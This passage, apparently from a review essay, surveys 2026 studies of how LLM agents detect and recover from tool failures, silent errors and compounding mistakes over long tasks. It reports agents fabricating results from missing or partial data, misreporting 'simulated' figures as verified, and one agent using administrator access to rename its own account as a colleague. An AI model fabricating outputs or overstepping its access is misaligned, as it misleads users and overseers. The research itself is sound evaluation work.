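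These averages don't show a severe failure in the Llama models. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time with the ordinary message. It stopped only 2% of the time when the note replaced the failed exchange, and 100% of the time when the exchange stayed and the note followed in a new user message. In an earlier test, the arrangement of the conversation influenced Llama-3.1-8B far more than a direct instruction did. An explicit order not to call any tool again produced no correct stops in 60 cases, while a new user message after the failed exchange produced 59.

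Another experiment injected errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, testing one model from each size group. With the ordinary message, the two models chose correctly about 21% and 23% of the time. Keeping the failed exchange and adding the note and advice raised this to 56% and 58%, but some of that gain presumably came from the advice. When the note and advice were held constant, keeping the exchange had a clear advantage only for the larger model, and under stricter scoring that advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

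### Is this control by content?

Without any advice, Qwen3-8B always retried when the error appeared in a note but never when it appeared in a tool message, though the outage was just as temporary in both cases. Models show a similar weakness when relabelling a false claim changes whether they reject it. By Shepherd's measure, Qwen3-8B has poor wide control over its recovery, because its success depends on where the error appears, which should make no difference. This supports those who deny that these systems have a stable identity, since they expected irrelevant changes in the context to alter the response.

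But presentation affects people too. A driver may overlook a warning light and then react when a passenger mentions the same fault, and we would still say she was guiding the car. It would be more worrying if she reacted the same way to every warning, as Qwen3-8B nearly did with ordinary tool messages. For several of the models, the better results with the note make such indifference to content unlikely. They responded to the content, but only when it came in a suitable form.

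The label on a message can also be informative, because outsiders can sometimes write text that ends up in a tool result. Developers therefore have a reason to make models wary of instructions found there. Woo and colleagues warn that a malicious error message might gain authority if a note repeats it in a user message. Such wariness could explain why Qwen3-8B seldom retried when the tool message included advice that retrying should work. But the model corrected every fixable call when the advice to do so was in the tool message, so it was not wary of all such advice. Wariness also doesn't explain why it failed to retry when there was no advice.

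The experiment used simple scenarios and open models, so the results may not hold for the most capable models. Qwen3's rate of retrying after an ordinary temporary error improved from 0% with 8 billion parameters to 32% with 32 billion, but two sizes of one model are a poor basis for predicting what a much stronger model would do.

### Repeating the failed call

Very small models have a different problem. When a harness adds a failed call and its error message to the context, it gives the model information about the failure and also a call to copy. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He created faulty calls in a simulated office, for example by leaving out a required argument or misnaming a tool. He then compared the probability of each faulty call before the attempt with its probability after the failure:

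gain = log *P*(failed call, before the attempt) − log *P*(failed call, after the failure)

A positive gain means that recording the failure makes the call less likely, as it should when the call is faulty. The gain was negative for all six models. On average, recording the failure multiplied the odds of each token (a word or part of a word) in the failed call by about 2.8.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The models could also have written something other than these four calls, so 0.54 is not the rate at which they repeated the failed one. When they always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the exact call 19% of the time after the failure and never before it. Two of the six models never reproduced it exactly.

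To find the cause, he replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that indicated neither success nor failure. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were about as likely to repeat the call after a message that it had succeeded as after a message that it had failed. In a second test, the models repaired short Python programs. The error messages pushed most of them slightly away from the faulty program, but copying had a much larger effect.

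An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition, because it returned the model to the context that had led to the mistake. The note in Woo and colleagues' experiment also removed the failed exchange but left information about the failure in its place.

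The copying problem seems to shrink as models grow. Gumaan found that the larger model in a family copied less, but he declined to predict the size at which the effect would disappear. In an exploratory analysis, Woo and colleagues later measured the same gain in most of their models. It averaged 0.45 per token in the smaller group and 0.52 in the larger, though the record still made the failed call more likely in about 12% of cases. For models of this size, repeating a bad call is probably less of a problem than failing to repeat a good one after an outage.

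### Stronger models on longer tasks

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested frontier models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. For each task, they chose in advance where a tool would fail. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so the agent should retry. If the fault is permanent, it affects every call to that tool, and the agent should find another route or stop if there is none. ToolMaze also has versions in which the tool returns wrong content without an error message.

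The researchers ran the faulty tasks with a standard prompt and again with a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined how to handle them. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three of the stronger models.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Temporary error, with warning | Permanent error | Permanent error, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 27.0 | 39.5 |
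| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 65.3 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 46.8 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 70.0% of fault-free tasks. Across all the faulty versions, including those without an error message, its success rate averaged 31.2% with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the warning.

Temporary errors lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 28 percentage points, and warning it about possible failures in the prompt restored nearly all of the loss. The model evidently could recover but often didn't without the warning. Frankfurt's driver, by contrast, needs no reminder that a child might run into the road. Not all strong models lack this readiness, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than two points without any warning.

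With the warning, the nine models in the study recovered from 81% of temporary errors but only 38% of permanent ones. Many of these agents can retry, but they are less reliable when they have to find another way to do the task or recognise that none exists. Zhu and colleagues varied the prompt but not the position of the error message, so their results don't show whether frontier models share the sensitivity to error delivery that Woo and colleagues found.

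Woo and colleagues improved results on ToolMaze by adding a layer to the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The layer keeps the failed exchange and adds advice in a new user message. Most of the improvement was on temporary errors, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%. Turning on the layer changes both the advice and how it is delivered, so this comparison does not separate their effects. The layer gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the reported errors and no advice for most of the others. A version that was given the type of each injected error, and put its advice in the tool message, scored 17 to 19 points higher. Good information about the error may therefore matter more than where it is placed.

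Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced the 24-task benchmark on which the layer made no measurable difference. He injected at most one fault per run into simulated systems for trading, travel booking and similar work. The reported faults are a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. Kraishan tested six models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. The agents acted as though there was a problem in 91.3% of runs with a reported fault, compared with 26.8% of runs with no injected fault. Some of the runs with no injected fault still contained real errors, such as a failed login.

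He judged recovery by comparing the final state of each faulty run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so many differences had nothing to do with the fault. Compared with that baseline, timeouts and renamed parameters did no clear harm, while a missing tool lowered the matching rate to 39.9%. This probably helps explain why Woo and colleagues' layer had no effect. The first two faults left little damage to repair, and the layer gave no advice about missing tools.

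Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with a similar model from the same family that did not use extended reasoning. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they did not recover more often. This count includes silent faults as well as reported ones. Changing the next action is not always an improvement, since the right response to a timeout is often to repeat the call.

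A small coding test casts more doubt on the perfect stopping scores that both models earned in the simple scenarios. Woo and colleagues gave an agent six tasks that required data from a service that always refused access. With the ordinary message, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in four of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three. In two runs with the smaller model and three with the larger, the agent wrote a results file anyway, which it could only have made up. With the layer on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file.

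In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) start the model partway through a task that has already gone wrong. Some of the flawed runs come from real agents. The researchers made others by inserting 14 types of error into correct runs, including timeouts, wrong arguments and steps in an impossible order. The model has to diagnose the problem and write a revised plan, which often runs several steps at once.

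Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 69.2 out of 100 when the error was recent and 66.9 when errors had spread over several rounds. It completed about 94% of the tasks in both cases, but its recovery strategy scored only 55.2 and 53.8. The strategy score penalises needless changes, unrepaired related damage and extra rounds of work. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score for recent errors, 81.8, but scored only 41.2 for strategy, so knowing what went wrong evidently does not guarantee an efficient repair. But Frankfurt's account requires a return to a workable course, which need not be the shortest, so the high completion rates are evidence of guidance even where the repairs were clumsy.

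*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds failures to existing tests of customer service and tool use. The researchers block some tools for the whole task to control whether the agent needs to retry, switch to another tool or stop. Any other call has a 40% chance of failing, with at most five such failures per task. There are six kinds of reported failure, such as rate limits and login errors, and three kinds of silent failure.

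Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. MiniMax-M2.5, one of the strongest of the seven, fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom support and from 81.5% to 54.5% on general tool use. The failure rate is deliberately high, so these figures are better evidence of the limits of recovery than of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

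### Training agents to recover

PALADIN trains agents on recorded tasks with injected errors and examples of how to recover from them. Kraishan reports that it raised the recovery rate from 23.75% in untrained agents to 89.86%. Agents can therefore learn to recover much better than they do by default. But they could be following learned routines when they recover from practised failures, so it is more informative to test whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar tools and errors.

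The Bench2Robust experiments provide some evidence about unfamiliar tools. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on shop tasks with injected failures. During training, the context contained what they call a tool memory, a text that lists alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often agents recover from each error.

They then tested the model on 402 new shop tasks with injected failures. The untrained model completed 20.1% of them. Training alone raised this to 26.4%, and the memory alone raised it to 36.9%. With both, the model completed 40.8%, still far below the roughly 64% it completed when no tools failed. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that the harness supplied.

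The gains were much smaller with unfamiliar tools. Without the memory, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three tasks out of 200) on general tool use. Any change on telecom tasks was too small to distinguish from noise. Adding a memory written for the new tools increased the airline gain to 9.0 points and the general one to 5.0. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smallest gains might not appear in a second run.

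In training, the model earned full credit for completing a task and partial credit for taking some of the required steps, but none for correctly stopping when every route was blocked. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that it learned when to stop. The failures in training and testing came from the same nine types, so the experiment shows only a slight transfer to new tools and does not show how the model would respond to a new kind of error.

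## What agents do when a tool fails without saying so

When a tool fails silently, the agent gets no error message and has to discover the problem itself. Suppose the agent in the competition example reads the rules before editing them, and the tool returns last year's copy. The text looks normal and contains no warning that it is out of date. The agent can catch the problem only by comparing the text with something else, such as the closing date it expected to find.

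Silent failures are a harder test of guidance than reported ones because the agent has to notice the problem without an error message. If the speedometer in Frankfurt's example sticks while the car gathers speed downhill, the driver can still notice how fast the trees are going past. After a silent failure, an agent has little to go on except the kind of mismatch between result and expectation that Chai and Railton describe.

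*RITE* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, treats an error as silent if the result has a valid format but wrong content and raises no exception. The tool is not always at fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool library, points out that a result can lose a qualifier, such as which organism a finding concerns, on its way to the agent. The call succeeds and the data are accurate, but the agent may misinterpret them.

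Agents notice some silent errors. In one test, Kraishan injected faults that changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, but left the format intact. The agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of these runs and carried on as if it were sound in the rest. That rate was far lower than when the tool reported an error, but more than twice as high as when he injected no fault. Asking the agent in the prompt to check each result made no detectable difference.

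### The renamed account

One published run shows how long an agent can act on a belief it never checks. The run comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark in which agents do office work in a simulated software company, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces it step by step. The agent, which used Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to use the company chat to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

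| What the agent did | Evidence on view |
|---|---|
| Opened the user administration page with its second browser action, logged in as an administrator | – |
| Changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner" | The directory now listed two users with that name |
| Guessed an address for the repository and another for a wiki, then searched the web twice | None of these attempts worked |
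| Opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex", asking for the address | The message header showed the wrong recipient |
| Reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply | The task was making no progress |

The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

The administration page and the chat had both done what the agent asked, so neither had an error to report. The agent was mistaken about what it had done. Waiting for a while would have been sensible if Alex had received the question, as the agent believed, but two screens indicated otherwise, and a long silence is also a reason to check the message again.

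*TheAgentCompany* describes the behaviour a little differently, under the heading "Deceiving oneself". It says the agent could not find the right person to ask, so it renamed another user as a shortcut. The log that Wang and colleagues examined shows that the agent renamed its own account, and that it had hardly looked for Alex before opening the administration page. The log doesn't show whether the agent was attempting a trick or was confused.

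This is a single run by a weak model. Even the best model in the benchmark's published results completed only 30% of the 175 tasks. The run shows that an agent can fail in this way, but not how often agents do.

### Evidence that no agent acted on

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share a task. In each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure, and for anything before the failure that contradicted the resulting error.

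In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, faults usually came early, with the median fault 18% of the way through the run. Most of the 95 faults were the agents' own mistakes rather than broken tools. Wrong decisions accounted for 42% and invented facts or results for 26%. But some of the invented details led to silent tool failures, as when an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path and the tool reported success.

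In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), contrary evidence appeared before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these runs, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. For example, one agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated", then reported those gyms as verified.

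In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

That last result is less bad for the agents than it sounds, because the method picked out a fault whose effects lasted to the end of the run, so it could not count a fault that an agent had fully repaired. The agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, the recorded fault came later than the step that human readers had previously labelled as decisive, in most cases because the agents had fixed the labelled mistake. Since all the runs had failed, they can't show how often agents notice an error, correct it and succeed.

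The annotation also needs checking, because a language model, Claude, did all of it and no person has yet repeated any of it. Claude placed the fault within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It read each run to the end before writing anything, and a clue can look much more obvious to a reader who knows the outcome.

When a system has several agents, it is harder to tell which one failed, because one may see the evidence while another makes the decision. In 55% of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, the harness supplied a final answer that no agent had written. These runs are evidence about how whole systems behave, but only indirect evidence about whether a single agent monitors its own work.

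### Wrong answers from partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied both successful and failed runs. They gave agents 30 tasks in a sandbox with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. Every task had an alternative route to the answer. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. It labelled answers as fabricated if they asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as honest failures if they reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

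The table shows the percentage of each outcome in 2,100 runs with faults.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. Two agents with similar recovery rates can therefore differ a lot in how they fail.

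Some of these answers come from correct work on incomplete data, so "fabricated" is a strong word for them. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the full table came to $48,750. The agent had correctly added up the rows it received but wrongly assumed that it had all of them.

The kind of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than which model was used. This table pools the four models and separates faults that returned an error from those that did not.

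| Fault | Error returned? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed data | No | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | Yes | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Yes | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Program exits with an error | Yes | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
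| Not found | Yes | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Partial data led to far more fabrication than any other fault. The true effect is probably larger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for example because the result had only one row. But malformed data, which also came without an error message, led to hardly more fabrication than a refused permission. The absence of an error message is therefore only part of the explanation. Malformed data may also be easier to notice, because a table with half its rows missing still looks normal.

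The faults also affected different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a tighter comparison that kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and 0% after a refusal. The smallest model's rates were 37% and 33%, so it often fabricated even when it had received no data.

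When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would have returned equally bad data, so it matters more that many agents apparently didn't compare the result with another source.

Written reasoning provides some protection against fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. So the agents do at least some of the monitoring themselves. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer problems, which seems to conflict with this, but he measured noticing by what the agent wrote after the tool result. An agent that changed course without comment would have counted as not noticing.

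Telling agents never to invent values lowered the fabrication rate from 15% to 6% after permission was refused, but did not help when the data were partial, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes its data are complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

Kaynar and colleagues also tried having a second, stronger model monitor the agent and program code check the final answer. This raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but on partial data fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The second model intervened only after an error had appeared, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

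### Outcome monitors

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a checker that doesn't need an error message. The checker is ordinary code that extracts regularities from fault-free runs, such as that prices are positive or that a search for a particular flight returns the same flight number. When a result breaks one of these regularities, the checker leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the broken regularity and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent could already call these tools, and it may ignore the note.

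On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notes and 90 (28.1%) with them. The notes turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. The standard prompt already included an instruction to consider whether returned data made sense. Without the notes, two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 runs whether or not they had a large reasoning allowance.

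Further tests suggest that the notes helped more by listing tools than by pointing out the error. When both versions included the list, a vague caution that the result might be unreliable did about as well as a precise diagnosis, with 43 and 40 successes in 114 runs. Another test added the vague caution to every tool result, with or without the list.

| Condition | Completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
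| No caution | 29 (25%) |
| Caution without the list | 30 (26%) |
| Caution with the list | 43 (38%) |

Panthi and Abdelfattah conclude that the note's effect comes from the list. That is a fair reading of the findings, but the caution was attached to every result, so it couldn't show which one was wrong. The test therefore doesn't show what an accurate warning would achieve by itself. The comparisons were also too small to reliably detect differences under about 18 percentage points.

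The checker detects only errors that its rules can express. When the researchers injected faults modelled on real incidents, it caught about 46% of them, and the notes did not raise the completion rate. It missed all 16 truncated results, and truncated data misled the agents most often in Kaynar and colleagues' tests.

### Does the agent lack monitoring or control?

The ToolMaze gain may mean that the agents have much of the skill needed to correct themselves but don't monitor their results well enough to use it unprompted. The agents still had to choose their own action after each note. Just after a note, they switched to a tool on the list in 48.6% of cases and to some other tool in 33.5%. They could have made the same calls without a note.

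The other reading is that the monitor supplies control that the agents lack. The checker found the fault and the list narrowed the search for a workaround, which made the agent's problem much easier, yet 230 of the 320 runs still failed. Zhu and colleagues' results also support this reading, since their agents usually failed to recover from permanent faults even when the tool reported them and the prompt had warned of failures. The 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on also suggest that better detection would not be enough.

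On present evidence, agents are weak at both monitoring and correction, and on ToolMaze their difficulty finding another route seems to matter at least as much as their failure to notice that a tool has failed. Treating the checker as part of the agent would raise the agent's measured control but wouldn't answer Buehler's question. The checker looks like a local process, because it applies fixed rules to each result regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

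A better experiment would vary the warning and the list separately, using the same silent faults throughout:

1. The agent receives no note.
2. It receives an accurate warning on the faulty result, without a list.
3. It receives the list on the faulty result, with no suggestion that anything is wrong.
4. It receives both the warning and the list.
5. The tool reports the failure openly, and the agent receives no note.

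Some correct results should carry false warnings, to check that the agent doesn't switch tools whenever it sees a note. If the accurate warning alone raised success well above the rate without a note, the agents must have been able to correct the error once they noticed it. If the list helped and the warning didn't, they didn't know the alternatives. The openly reported failures would show how well the agents can recover when they don't have to detect the failure themselves.

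Even if a warning worked, researchers would not know whether the agent could have noticed the fault without it. To find out, they could stop each run just after the faulty result and ask a copy of the model, with the same context, whether the result is correct for that call. They would also need to ask about sound results, so that a copy couldn't do well by rejecting everything. If the copy could tell good results from bad but the uninterrupted agent continued despite the faulty ones, the model would be able to detect faults but the agent would not be using that ability. An outside monitor that caught the fault would be adding an ability the agent lacks only if the copy couldn't tell the results apart.

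## How errors accumulate over a long task

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more later steps. In March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun brought a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to a debate at New York University. An autoregressive model generates each word from the words before it, so a wrong word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If errors compound this way, an agent might occasionally recover from a failed tool call but still have almost no control over a task of several hundred steps.

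### The compounding argument

The argument rests on two assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state explicitly. The chance of getting a step right, *p*, is the same at every step and does not depend on earlier steps. The agent also never corrects an error, so one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *N* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

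P(success) = *p*^*N*

The horizon *H* is the length at which this chance falls to one half. Setting *p*^*H* = 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(0.5), so:

*H* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69) and is less than 1% at 500 steps.

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.693 ÷ (1 − *p*), so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it raises the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

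The assumption that the agent never corrects an error matters most for the question of guidance, because it comes close to assuming that the agent has no guidance. Even a driver with steady hands would soon leave the road if he could never correct the steering.

### Adding recovery

Suppose that an agent makes errors at a rate *q* per step, and that it catches and undoes a share *r* of them before they do lasting harm. Only the remaining errors count against it, so the rate that matters is *q*(1 − *r*), and the horizon becomes:

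*H* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (*q* = 0.01) and corrects 90% of its errors (*r* = 0.9), its effective error rate is 0.001 and its horizon is about 693 steps. It therefore does as well as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none.

With a warning, agents on ToolMaze recovered from 81% of temporary errors and 38% of permanent ones. For an agent that made errors at a rate of 0.01, these recovery rates would give horizons of about 365 and 112 steps. This is only a rough illustration, since an agent may be better or worse at recovering from its own mistakes than from injected tool failures.

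The formula also treats every error as either caught in time or fatal, but an agent often works for a while with a mistake it could still fix. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean (no error), contaminated (an error the agent can still undo), and failed (beyond repair). At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *u* or fails with probability *b*.

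| State now | Clean at the next step | Contaminated at the next step | Failed at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
| Contaminated | *u* | 1 − *u* − *b* | *b* |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, an agent that never recovers has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing for good. A 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step raises that to about 60%. Wang and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not measure them in real agents.

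A contaminated run eventually recovers with probability *u* ÷ (*u* + *b*), which is 0.25 ÷ 0.30 here, or about 83%. This corresponds to *r* in the simpler formula. It depends on how quickly the agent finds the error compared with how quickly the error does lasting damage. If rules with the wrong closing date go out to entrants in the evening, an agent that notices the error the next morning is too late.

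In this model, an uncorrected error can lead to permanent failure, but it does not make further errors more likely. Some evidence suggests that real errors do make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The difference could be because some files are hard to edit. Another study they cite controlled for the model and the task. It found that when a tool call departed from the usual route, the chance that the next call would also depart from it was 22.7 percentage points higher. The most direct way to test whether errors cause further errors is to insert some into an agent's history and see whether more follow.

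### A long task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. They used a task that is easy at every step and supplied both the plan and the knowledge it required. The context contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. With two words per turn, for example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) make 57, and then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring the total down to −39.

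The main experiment used one word per turn and tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. None of the models reasoned before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the compounding formula, a horizon of 15 steps corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per step, lower than the model's accuracy at the start.

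The difference arises because accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues measured this with turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest update is correct given the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Assuming a constant error rate is therefore too optimistic for these models.

The models stayed almost perfectly accurate over many turns when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers that the researchers gave them directly, and faster when they also had to look up each number. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although they had no more knowledge of the dictionary than the small ones.

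### Self-conditioning

Accuracy might fall over time because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and controlled how many were wrong. If the model does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even though every earlier answer is right, the length of the context must be the cause. If it does worse still when some earlier answers are wrong, the errors themselves also reduce accuracy.

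Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning.

Larger size helped only when the history contained no errors. Given a perfect history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100. With errors in the history, their accuracy fell as smaller models' did. This is probably because developers train language models to continue a text in the most plausible way, and a text full of wrong sums plausibly continues with another wrong sum. Models learn from worked examples in a prompt in much the same way, and larger models are better at it, which may be why self-conditioning did not shrink with size. Gumaan, however, found that larger models copied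 failed calls less.

Self-conditioning is a serious problem for the view that agents guide their own recovery. A driver who drifts towards the kerb has a reason to steer back, but for these models, a record of past mistakes made later answers worse.

It is harder to say how often this happens in tool-using agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three benchmarks and looked for cases where an agent repeated earlier mistakes until the task failed.

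| Benchmark | Failures that resembled self-conditioning |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 48% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 33% |
| GAIA (questions that require research and tools) | 20% |

These are rough estimates of how many failures looked like self-conditioning. They don't measure its effect, because nobody altered the agents' histories, and some of the cases have other explanations. For example, an agent that misreads a request may search the wrong shop pages many times for that reason alone, without the earlier searches causing the later ones.

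### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The second is that the experiment removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have let the model approach each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, which supports the second explanation.

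Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step. They had not had the same training as the Qwen3 reasoning models, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so the comparison does not show which of these differences explains the result.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up in a single answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could manage more than six words. Four reasoning models managed far more.

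| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the limits of current models, but they suggest how low the effective error rate can be. If every step carried the same risk, GPT-5 would have to make a lasting error only about once in 10,000 steps to reach 2,176 steps with 80% accuracy. The score counts only the final total, so a model that made an error and corrected it while reasoning would get full credit. This error rate therefore describes *q*(1 − *r*) and doesn't show whether GPT-5 made very few errors or corrected many.

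Errors can also accumulate within a model's reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes how a wrong value or assumption leads to further errors each time the model reuses it. Correcting the original error greatly reduces the later ones, but many apparent corrections change only the wording and leave the wrong value in place. A model may therefore be unaffected by wrong answers from earlier turns and still be misled by a mistake in its current reasoning.

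Reasoning models also start fewer checks of their own work when extra material makes the context longer, according to *Reasoning Shift* (2026). In one experiment, the researchers took reasoning that two models had written with a long context, added a sentence telling them to check everything again, and let them continue with or without the long context. Checking improved the answers in both cases, but more without the extra material. If the same holds for agents, *r* falls as a task goes on, and the effective error rate rises even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

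### Ignoring an error and correcting it

The Qwen3 result is good news for using these models on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence of guidance than it may seem, because a model can avoid being influenced by its past errors without doing anything about them.

The measures that Sinha and colleagues used do not distinguish between these. Task accuracy counts a run as failed from its first mistake onwards, even if the model later returns to the right total, and the researchers acknowledge that this gives no credit for self-correction. Their turn accuracy counts a turn as correct if the model adds the next number correctly, even to a wrong total. After one mistake, a model could therefore score perfectly on every remaining turn while its total stayed wrong.

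Another of their experiments shows how this can happen. When they removed all but the most recent turns from the context of Gemma3 12B, which does not reason before answering, it kept going for longer. The model had fewer old mistakes to imitate, so it was less likely to make new ones. But it still had to add each new number to the latest total, so if that total was wrong, the error would remain, and the model no longer had the earlier turns it would have needed to find it.

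Sinha and colleagues had less success when they told models to check the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the extra work then filled up their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

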